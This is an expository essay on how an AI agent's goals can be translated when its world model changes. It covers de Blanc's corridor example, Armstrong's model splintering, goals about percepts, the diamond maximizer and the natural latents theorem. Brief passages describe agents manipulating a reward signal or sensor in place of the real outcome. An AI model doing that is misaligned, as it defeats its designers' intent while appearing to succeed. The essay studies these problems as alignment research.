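De Blanc's method works on finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving to each new state, with one column per previous state. Another matrix, A, gives the probabilities of each reading, which depend only on the new state, with one column per state.

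Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. For each new state, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each of the old states. The agent then values the new state at the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i, and U is the old utility function, the translated function is

(U∘φ)(j) = φ₁ⱼU(1) + φ₂ⱼU(2) + …

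De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in those names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a pairing. Only the last requirement matters in practice, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with an identical one. De Blanc expects old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

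To find φ, he also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.) With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent translates its current state into the old model with φ, looks up what the action does there, and translates the result back with ψ. Computer scientists call this mutual simulation "bisimulation". The sensor readings in the two models should also match.

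The simulation is usually imperfect, so de Blanc measures its error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For true probabilities p and approximate probabilities q, this is

D(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

It is zero if p and q are equal, and infinite if q gives probability zero to something that can actually happen. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and ψ are those that minimise

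Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The first two terms measure how badly the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure how badly the new model simulates the old one.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

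To find φ and ψ, a simple hill-climbing program started with random maps and kept making small improvements. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth cell with the old third. It divided the new third cell between the old second (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The table shows the results of applying this φ to de Blanc's goal and two others.

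| Goal in the old corridor | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand anywhere except the ends | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The first two goals translate as most people would want (the difference between 0.999 and 1 is negligible). The third is harder because the old second cell was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the second cell is one step from the left end, but the third is two steps from the right end. The agent should stand in the second cell if the designers wanted it within reach of a light switch at the left end, or in the third if they wanted it exactly two steps from a heater at the right end.

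Under the translated goal, the agent goes to the second cell, but the third is worth about half as much. The third cell has this value even if the agent knows it is there, and the value affects which risks the agent takes. The agent would leave the third cell for a 60% chance of the second and a 40% chance of an end, which is correct if the light switch matters and wrong if the heater does. If the chance of reaching the second cell were only 40%, the agent would stay in the third.

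The half comes from how de Blanc measures error. Suppose φ matched the new third cell entirely with the old second cell. A simulated step to the left would then end in the old first cell, which the program's ψ sends back to the new first cell. The agent actually arrives in the new second cell, so the simulation would give the true result zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite. Matching the third cell entirely with the old third cell makes the divergence infinite for a step to the right. Dividing the cell avoids both infinities, but the simulation is still poor. It gives a 51% chance that a step left from the third cell reaches the left end, and only a 36% chance that it reaches the second cell. A measure with a milder penalty for giving the true result zero probability wouldn't have to divide the cell, and might value it differently.

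De Blanc found it interesting that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true for the end cells but holds less well for the middle ones. The new model's third cell returns to itself with probability 0.276, and is more likely to end up in the second cell (0.360) or the fourth (0.355).

He called the method ad hoc. The search found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves, so a single run could have produced a worse map. The calculation also isn't feasible for large models. The method assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he left continuous models and models with different time steps to others.

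Even with a faster search, φ couldn't distinguish states that behave in exactly the same way, because it depends only on structure. Suppose a box that nobody can ever open contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and its contents affect no sensor. A map that pairs the old model's diamond state with the new model's glass state has no error, just like the correct map. An agent that valued the diamond could therefore end up valuing the glass.

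The translated utilities are also always averages of old ones, so no state in the new model can be valued above the best state in the old model or below the worst. If several new states correspond to a single old state, they all get its value. For example, a hospital system whose old model defined life by a beating heart would value a brain-dead patient on a ventilator as highly as any other patient with a beating heart, because the old model didn't distinguish between them.

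Colthurst (2013) made a similar complaint, that U∘φ "type-checks" but probably isn't the utility function the agent really wants. He also thought that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct φ, because evidence that is strong enough to replace a model tends to suggest the mapping too. Special relativity, for example, limited relative speeds to at most c, but also explained how to combine them. Two speeds u and v in the same direction add up to

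(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

which is very close to u + v for ordinary speeds. This is a good point about physics, where the new theory had to explain why the old one worked so well. The agent in the corridor gets less help. It may find that walking from end to end takes four steps instead of three, but this doesn't tell it which cell it had overlooked.

*Extension & Universality* starts from a map like de Blanc's but proposes a different test for the result, that a good change of ontology should leave the old best decisions best. For example, someone who adds a variable to a statistical model of exam scores should still judge the new model by how small its errors are. This is a reasonable check on familiar cases, but it is too strict as a general rule. Doctors who learned about bacteria had good reason to start washing their hands, although their goal of keeping patients alive hadn't changed.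 The post acknowledges that its statements still need to be made precise.

### Refinement and refactoring

Armstrong's formalism allows for new situations that don't correspond to any old one. He describes a model as a triple (F, E, Q). F is the model's set of features, and E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q gives the probability of one set of environments given another. In the ideal gas model, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q lets us predict any one feature from the other three. E makes a model's limits part of the model. Newtonian mechanics, for example, covers only environments where speeds and gravitational fields are not too extreme.

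Suppose M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a new model. To compare it with the old one, we need a map q that assigns old environments to some or all of the new ones and leaves no old environment out. If E₁ is a set of old environments, q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that correspond to them. M* is a refinement of the old model if the probabilities

Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

are at least as good as Q(E₁ | E₂), by whatever mix of accuracy and simplicity we have chosen.

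The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law in this sense. It is

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where P is pressure, V volume, n the number of moles, T temperature and R a constant. The number b is the volume that a mole of the molecules takes up, and a measures how strongly they attract each other. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The map q simply forgets the features that distinguish one gas from another, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions correspond to the same old environment. Averaged over the different gases, the new equation is at least as accurate as the old one.

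A refactoring carries a reward function R over to the refined model. It is any reward function R* such that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that has an old counterpart. This is the same composition as de Blanc's U∘φ, with q in place of φ. The difference is in what happens elsewhere. De Blanc's φ gives every new state some mixture of old ones, so it always produces a value. Armstrong's q can leave new environments unmatched, and there R* can take any value at all. His version gives fewer answers, but it doesn't hide the places where somebody still has to make a decision.

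### The furred red cube

Armstrong's main example, borrowed from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a factory with two kinds of object. One kind is red, smooth and cube-shaped, and doesn't glow in the dark. The other is blue, furred and egg-shaped, and does glow. The old model has only colour and texture as features, and the reward is the number of red objects. The refined model adds shape and glow.

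Counting red objects is one refactoring of this reward. Counting cubes is another, and so is

α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark,

for any numbers α, β, γ and δ that add up to 1, where each feature counts 1 for an object that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. An ordinary red cube has all four features and scores 1, while a blue egg has none and scores 0. As long as the factory contains only these two kinds, all the refactorings agree, so the reward hasn't splintered even though the new model can describe a blue cube.

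A cube that is red and dark but furred separates them. It lacks only smoothness, so it scores 1 − β.

| Refactoring | Red cube | Blue egg | Furred red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average of all four features | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Since β can be any number, the furred cube can have any value. In Armstrong's example, the factory holds about a billion red cubes and a trillion blue eggs, but a single furred cube is enough to make the refactorings give different values.

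The last rule in the table is one of Armstrong's examples. It subtracts a point for being red, although the designers meant to reward redness. It still agrees with them about every training object, and it can work well when the system sees only an object's colour. According to Q, red objects are nearly always smooth, dark cubes, so the system infers the other features and counts the object correctly. Good performance in such a test therefore doesn't show that a system has learned the designers' rule.

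New features don't always make the translation ambiguous. Suppose a better camera shows that some red cubes are reddish purple and some eggs are bluish purple. The old red now corresponds to two new colours, but nothing in the factory falls between cubes and eggs, so the sensible refactorings still agree.

People's loyalties can split too. In *“Generalised” models*, a talk about automating the extension of moral categories, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia existed under communist rule, this person could serve Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia together, and rarely had to ask how much each one mattered. After the country broke up, they had to choose. Even if their conduct in the 1980s was sincere and consistent, it might not determine which choice would be faithful to it.

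### Natural refactorings

Taken literally, the definition of refactoring makes almost every reward splinter. One possible rule counts all red objects except a particular ordinary cube that arrives tomorrow. As with grue, such rules would create disagreement about any new object. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which must be simple to define and match the old reward at least approximately in the old cases. A refinement splinters a reward if several natural refactorings disagree noticeably about cases that can occur.

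Natural refactoring isn't transitive. Suppose that in training all red objects are cubes and all blue ones are eggs, but elsewhere colour and shape are independent. The system's first model has colour as its only feature and covers only the training environment, where its reward is the number of red objects. When the system extends this model to the world outside training, the natural refactoring is to keep counting red objects, because the model has no other feature. Later it adds shape. Counting red objects is again the natural refactoring, because the situations already covered by the second model include red eggs and blue cubes, and counting cubes would give different rewards there.

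Each step has one natural result. But if the system goes directly from the training environment to the final model, there are two natural results, because "red" and "cube" fit the training rewards equally well. The system settled on colour in the first step, when it couldn't yet represent the alternative, and treated that choice as part of the goal in the second.

Armstrong concludes that a system should always look for splintering by comparing its current model with the training environment, rather than with its most recent version of the reward. This also works for features that nobody noticed during training. Suppose the system learns that all the red cubes it trained on contained palladium and all the blue eggs vanadium, and then finds many red cubes with vanadium. If it has been counting red objects ever since training, it may not notice that its reward is ambiguous, but going back to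 the training objects would show that "contains palladium" explains their labels as well as "red" does. It can recover this alternative only if the training objects still exist or someone recorded enough about what they contained.

### What "simple" and "natural" leave open

Armstrong acknowledges that his definition is loose. It relies on the word "simple" and on approximate agreement, but doesn't specify how to measure simplicity or how much error is acceptable. He suggests treating naturalness and splintering as matters of degree, which removes the need for a sharp boundary but still requires a scale.

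One of his examples shows that a programmer could make a rule look more or less natural just by choosing between two features that contain the same information. The new feature might be the temperature T, in kelvin, or its difference d from the standard temperature of 273.15 kelvin. Suppose all the training took place at the standard temperature, and consider the rule that adds this difference to the number of red objects. The rule fits all the training rewards because the difference was always zero. With d as the feature, the rule is "red objects plus d". With T, it is "red objects plus T − 273.15", which looks less natural because it contains such a specific number.

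Measuring how closely features are related doesn't avoid this. *Generalised models* (2021) adds up the uncertainty in each feature and subtracts the uncertainty in the whole model, in bits. The result is zero if the features are independent and grows as they predict each other better. In its example, pressure and volume are whole numbers from 1 to 4, all sixteen combinations are equally likely, and temperature is their product. Pressure and volume contribute 2 bits each, temperature contributes about 3.08, and the whole model has 4, so the result is 2 + 2 + 3.08 − 4 = 3.08 bits. If we list temperature a second time under another name, the result doubles to about 6.16, even though the gas is the same.

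An unnatural exception can also be correct. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave these two alone, although "every red cube except this one" is the sort of rule that naturalness is supposed to exclude. The robot would need to know about display cases, visitors and managers before this rule seemed natural. Armstrong's framework could represent those features, but it can't make the robot look for them.

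De Blanc's method also depends on a judgment about which translation is natural, although it produces a number without using that word. He had to choose how to measure distance, and he gave errors about movement and errors about sensor readings equal weight. Someone who cared more about sensors could choose other weights and might get a different φ. His criterion is no easier to justify than Armstrong's, but it is easier to test because it explicitly defines the natural translation for small models.

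### The category of generalised models

Armstrong later developed his triples into generalised models, using category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the transformations between them. In *Generalised models as a category*, a transformation is a relation r that connects environments in one model to environments in another. A transformation can transfer probability along these connections, so r must satisfy Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) for every set E₀ of environments in the first model, and the same condition in reverse. Refinements, simplifications and added features can all fit this pattern. *Generalised models* adds imperfect transformations for cases where one model is partly wrong, such as the move from Newton to Einstein. The imperfection is the smallest total change to the two sets of probabilities that would make them compatible. Armstrong wrote that he was "not fully sold"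 on category theory, and that he would work on practical questions first and then see whether the formalism helped. In his talk, he rates the framework as easily universal, but says that it doesn't integrate features well, leaves out improvements to Q, and doesn't make the transitions between models easy to understand.

Those are serious gaps, since the transitions were the reason for building the framework. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, points out a more basic difficulty, which is that it isn't yet clear which transformations the theory should allow. Until that is settled, there are few theorems to prove about them. A relation either connects two environments or doesn't, whereas the models use probabilities, so the post suggests replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over both models' features, from which each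 model's probabilities can be recovered. It also argues that none of the conditions for imperfect transformations captures the kind of relationship that matters, citing Armstrong's treatment of ordinary Bayesian updating as an example.

### Goals about percepts

We could try to avoid the difficulty of translation by stating goals in terms that never need it, such as an agent's percepts, the readings from its sensors. The set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It considers all the computer programs that could have produced its percepts and always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. If it moves from classical to quantum physics, the probabilities of these programs change, as they do after any observation, but its goal stays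 the same.

De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. Designers want an agent to change something in its environment, but a reward signal only stands in for that change. The agent may therefore manipulate the signal instead, as with the carbon dioxide sensors. He accepts that humans and other animals rely on similar rewards, but says they do so only partly.

We can also state the objection in Armstrong's terms. Suppose a system has five features for the actual objects in the factory, including their metal content, and five more for its detectors' readings of them. The two sets always agree in training, so "maximise the detector signal" and "make real red cubes" are both refactorings of the same reward. A goal about percepts is then one of the candidates, and usually the wrong one. A system that keeps both sets of features can at least detect when they start to disagree. AIXI's goal concerns only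 the signal, so AIXI has no reason to work out which goal its designers meant.

Defining a goal in terms of percepts doesn't avoid every choice between interpretations. In the four-cell corridor, the sensors give the same reading in the second and third cells, so the designers can't express the goal of standing in the second cell with a single reading. They could instead specify a history, such as seeing the left end and then stepping right once, or seeing the right end and then stepping left twice. These histories end in the same cell in the old corridor but in different places in the new one. A designer who specifies either history has therefore already chosen between interpretations, probably without realizing it.

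### Preferences about events

Another approach keeps goals about the world but doesn't state them in terms of complete states. Standard utility theory often begins with fully described worlds, gives each a value, and calculates the value of anything less specific as an average. An agent that replaces its physics then needs a new set of worlds and a new function. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory, with axioms due to the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences apply directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "the patient recovers". Each event has a probability P and a desirability V. If A and B can't both happen, then

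V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The theory doesn't need a most detailed level of description, because it can keep dividing events into smaller ones. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has defended this approach as an alternative to utility functions over complete worlds. One advantage in an ontological crisis is that someone can prefer that a patient recovers without having preferences about atoms, and can keep that preference when physicists change their minds about what atoms are.

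The formula doesn't determine what happens when an event divides in an unexpected way, though. Suppose an agent gives "the patient's heart is beating" a desirability of 10, and then learns about brain death. Given a beating heart, it thinks there is a 99% chance that the brain is working and a 1% chance that it is dead. It could give both possibilities a desirability of 10. It could also give the working brain 10.1 and the dead brain 0.1, because

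0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 10.

Both assignments fit the old preference, but they support opposite decisions about the ventilator. The agent also has to recognise "the patient recovers" in its new model. If that model describes only quantum fields, this is the original problem again. Jeffrey's theory has the advantage of not requiring a value for every microscopic state, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the old events.

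### Rescuing the utility function

In such cases, Yudkowsky recommends a default of looking for the thing one valued in the new theory and continuing to value it there. Someone who valued keeping people warm, for example, has no reason to stop when they learn that heat is the motion of molecules. *Rescuing the utility function*, a page on the technical explainer site Arbital, presents this as the counterpart in moral philosophy to "saving the phenomena", the rule that new scientific theories must still account for ordinary observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, for instance, had to explain why it appears to rise and set each day.

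This advice is sensible, and it rules out the drastic conclusion that a value was meaningless because its old definition failed. It is less useful when the new theory offers more than one replacement for the old concept, such as physical temperature and felt warmth. It is also hard to apply when the value depended on something that has no replacement, such as the balance of Aristotle's elements in a patient.

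Yudkowsky and other AI safety researchers have studied the problem using a deliberately simple goal, making diamond, so that nobody has to explain human values to the machine. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the task of writing a program that would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. To limit other complications, the program is assumed to have unlimited computing power, run on a processor separate from the world it acts on, and meet no other agents like itself.

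Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* makes the definition more precise. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the utility is the total time that all such atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, measured in a way that works in relativity. The page says that any crisp definition will do, provided that whatever scores highest is something we would call diamond. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, would score lower than diamond because only one of the five carbon atoms in each molecule is bound to four others. But in lonsdaleite, a rarer form of carbon with a different crystal structure, every atom away from the surface qualifies, just as in diamond. Some people call it hexagonal diamond and might be satisfied with it, but a jeweller might not be.

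Defining the goal is easier than applying the definition to whatever model the agent learns. *Ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulations of atoms as physicists understood them in 1900, so that programmers can count the carbon bonds in every hypothesis directly. But our universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so none of these hypotheses describes it correctly. With unlimited computing power, the agent could still find one that predicts its observations, such as a world of classical atoms that form an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's sensors. Under this hypothesis, only carbon atoms in the imagined computer would count, so the agent's goal would still be well defined but would have nothing to do with the diamonds in front of it.

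The obvious remedy is to let the agent learn nuclear and quantum physics, but its goal must then be translated into the new model. A chemist can tell the agent that a nucleus with six protons does nearly everything the old model's carbon atom did, and that carbon-14 should count as carbon even though it slowly decays into nitrogen. If the agent learns a theory that no chemist has seen, it has to find the counterpart of the carbon atom by itself, and none of these methods guarantees that the new model will contain one.

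## When is a concept guaranteed to have a counterpart in another model of the same world?

A chemist can tell a diamond-making agent what to count as carbon in quantum physics only because quantum physics happens to contain something that behaves like the carbon atom in the older model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which such a counterpart must exist. It proves that a concept with two particular properties can be reconstructed from any other model that makes the same predictions about certain observations and fully explains how those observations are connected. It also proves that, without further assumptions, no other concepts have this guarantee.

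### The theorem

Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models contain latent variables, which are quantities a model infers to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, temperature is a latent variable in a model that observes only the positions and speeds of molecules. Alice and Bob may use completely different latent variables, but they agree on the probability of every combination of values of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each observation can be very large, such as the state of every molecule in one region of a gas.

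A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who knows Λ then learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. The latent is redundant if we can work it out from either observation alone, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Either X₁ or X₂ alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because the molecules move chaotically and, once the temperature is known, X₁ gives almost no further information about X₂. Both properties hold only approximately here.

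The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose that Bob's latent M mediates and Alice's latent R is redundant, and take any value m of M. Given m, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of these are R, so R is independent of itself. For every value r, this means

P(R = r | m) = P(R = r | m)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so exactly one value of R is possible given m. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that show which variables depend on which, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a more compact algebraic proof.

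Conversely, if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, it must be natural. Bob might not summarise anything and might use X₁ itself as his latent. This mediates trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more from seeing it again. The guarantee covers this case, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since the theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate, it is natural. Without that assumption, a constant such as 7 would also meet the guarantee, because it is a function of any latent Bob might use.

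The proof that Bob's latent determines Alice's assumes only that hers satisfies redundancy and his satisfies mediation. This is useful if Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, because the machine's latent can contain far more than the person's concept and still determine it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

### Two batches of coin flips

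Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure uncertainty in bits of entropy. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit before anyone sees it, and zero bits afterwards. The redundancy error ε_red is the most entropy that can remain in R after someone has seen just one of the observations. The mediation error ε_med is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, and shows how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given M. The entropy of R given M is then at most

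ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias, the probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is approximately redundant, because both batches nearly always have the same majority.

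The exceptions occur when the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the exceptions fall in a range about 0.06 wide. In that range the majority has roughly one bit of entropy, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058. Since the mediation error is zero, the entropy of the majority given the bias is at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound can be halved, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly and only the second batch contributes an error.

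This example illustrates the first half of the theorem, that a mediator determines whatever is redundant. The majority result isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate. A batch with 900 heads predicts about 900 heads in the next batch, which is more specific than predicting a majority of heads.

The bias looks like a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls. But *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) points out that doubling a sample halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information however large the first batch was. For Carol's coin, the first thousand flips supply about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second thousand add about half a bit. Whether that is a small error depends on how precisely someone needs to know the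 bias.

### The effect of noise

The captioned faces show how easily an exact natural latent can disappear. Let X₁ be the expression and X₂ the caption, and suppose half the faces smile. If the captions always match the expressions, there is a natural latent with two values, one for smiling faces captioned "happy" and one for unsmiling faces captioned "sad".

Now suppose a worker replaces one caption in every hundred with the result of a coin toss. All four combinations of face and caption are then possible. A redundant latent must give a smiling face marked "happy" and a gloomy face marked "happy" the same value, because they have the same caption. It must also give the gloomy face the same value whether its caption is "happy" or "sad". All four combinations therefore get the same value, and the latent carries no information.

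*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) calculates the loss for two variables related in this way. The mutual information, which measures how much each variable reveals about the other, falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. But the information that someone could extract with certainty from either variable alone falls from 1 bit to zero, so a theory of natural latents has to be a theory of approximations.

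For two observations that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out how good the approximation can be. If a latent mediates exactly, then someone who has seen one observation can still learn at least

½ log₂(1 + ρ)

bits about the latent from the other. Strangely, this loss grows as the observations become more alike. It approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Allowing some error in both conditions helps, but for highly correlated observations the larger of the two errors is still at least about a fifth of a bit. Wentworth and Lorell's measure of redundancy is stricter, so it can't give a smaller error.

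Losing a fifth of a bit matters little for a quantity like temperature, which we can measure to many decimal places, but it would be more serious for a yes-or-no concept such as "happy", which carries at most one bit. The calculation also allows latents that are partly random. It is still unknown whether a latent without any randomness can always do about as well, and Wentworth and Lorell have offered a $500 prize for an answer. They once announced a proof but withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw.

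### When the agents make different predictions

Alice and Bob have to assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, which is a demanding assumption when one theory replaces another. People often change theories because the new one predicts better. De Blanc's agent reached the end of its corridor later than expected, and so learned that the corridor had five cells. The discovery that water is H₂O also brought new predictions, such as what happens when an electric current passes through water.

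The error bound doesn't cover disagreements of this kind. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post on the same theory, shows why no similar bound holds for them. Suppose X₁ is a message of a million random bits sent through a cable, and X₂ is what comes out the other end. Alice is almost certain that the cable works perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and produces random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

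Alice's natural latent is the message, which contains a million bits. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends of the cable have nothing in common. Each latent meets both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The agents' predictions diverge by only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits. If the first 50 bits of a message came through correctly, Bob would consider the two views equally likely, and a few more would convince him of Alice's.

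Alice and Bob seem to have very different beliefs, and the divergence seems to be a bad measure of closeness. The example is still troubling for concept extrapolation, because a short experiment can give scientists good reason to adopt a new ontology. A theory about concepts that survive such changes has to handle cases where a small amount of evidence is decisive.

One partial repair is to construct the latent by resampling, which means redrawing each observation from its probability distribution given the other one. In the cable example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the message, but Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any particular value of the latent would imply about the message. The post proves a bound on this disagreement for other distributions, but the bound weakens as the number of observations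 grows.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) considers an agent that divides its belief among several distributions, and proves that a latent which stays natural however the agent changes the weights is natural over each distribution. This suggests a test: someone undecided between an old theory and a new one could rely only on concepts that are natural at every weighting. In the cable example, the test correctly rejects both latents, because the message stops being redundant if the cable is broken and the empty latent stops mediating if the cable works. Another version of the theory replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. It handles agents who make different predictions better, but they must have the same data to explain.

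The theorem is easier to apply if we choose observations on which the theories agree, since Alice and Bob can disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it this way to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in future theories. Newton's "mass" would have passed this check. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two separate series of experiments in which a body collides with others at everyday speeds. Either series is enough to determine the body's mass, and the mass explains what the two have in common. Relativity makes nearly the same predictions about these experiments, so it should contain something that determines the mass.

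Special relativity contains two quantities that match Newtonian mass at low speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use for a body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light. The theorem can guarantee that a concept has a counterpart where the old and new theories agree, but that counterpart may have several extensions to cases where they don't.

### What the guarantee leaves out

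Many of the things people care about leave no redundant record. No observation reveals whether the unopenable box holds the diamond or the glass, and a person may hide their unhappiness so well that neither their face nor their behaviour reveals it. Other concepts are redundant only for a while. Before ventilators, "alive" was close to a natural latent over the heart and the brain, because checking either was usually enough to tell whether someone was alive. Once ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had died, the guarantee failed in the very cases where doctors needed a new definition.

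The result also depends on how someone divides the world into observations. If X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of a face, the expression is a good candidate for a natural latent, since a smile usually shows on both sides. If they are the first and second halves of the caption, the candidate is the word. Both latents would remain even if smiles and captions stopped matching. Designers could therefore separate the two readings of "happy" without examples of gloomy faces captioned "happy". But to choose the right observations, they must already suspect that the face and the caption might not always match.

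Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't provide it, though the proof suggests a procedure. One would set Bob's latent to some value, have his model generate a possible X₁, and apply Alice's function f₁ to the result. For a neural network, one would first have to identify the activations that make up the latent, check that they mediate, and find a way to generate observations from them. The translation might be too complicated to compute, since the theorem would hold even if Bob's model stored its latent in encrypted form. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

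### Whether neural networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell expect many different systems to learn natural latents wherever natural latents exist. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can have, so a system with limited capacity that predicts one observation from another has a reason to use it. It also contains everything that both observations record redundantly, so it suits a system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if babies had to consider every possible meaning, and that engineers have successfully merged neural networks trained separately.

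In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made the stronger claim that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested this by giving pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the nearest neighbours in each model's activations and measured the fraction that the two models shared, so a score of 1 would mean the neighbours were always the same. Better language models tended to agree more with the vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

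Olah and colleagues had made a related claim about individual features in 2020. They found similar edge and curve detectors in several image classifiers with different designs, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects, but they called their evidence anecdotal. Edges are an easy case, because detecting them is close to the best way of compressing small patches of a picture. Shared edge detectors are therefore weak evidence that networks will share a concept of "dog", and weaker still for "happy". These findings also don't settle whether sparse autoencoders learn matching dictionaries from different networks.

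Two networks can have a high score for shared neighbours and still extend a concept differently. Suppose one classifies pictures by the face and the other by the caption. They could agree about every neighbour among the original training pictures and still give opposite answers about a gloomy face marked "happy". Tests of convergence bear on concept extrapolation only if they include pictures that separate features that usually occur together.

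*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* proposes a prediction that researchers could test in networks. If two observers see many features of an object and their views overlap more for some features than others, the best shared concept should keep the strongly overlapping features and drop the others one at a time. For example, a shared concept of a distant animal might keep its shape and lose its colour completely, rather than blur every feature slightly.

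The convergence that researchers have found has a less ambitious explanation. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take, and language models learn from text people chose to write. Both kinds of data are about objects of a size people can see and handle, and about things that matter to them. It isn't surprising that two networks learn something similar from a photograph of a car and a sentence about one. Networks also have similar designs and training methods, which give them similar preferences among the rules that fit the data. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems might learn concepts with no counterpart among ours.

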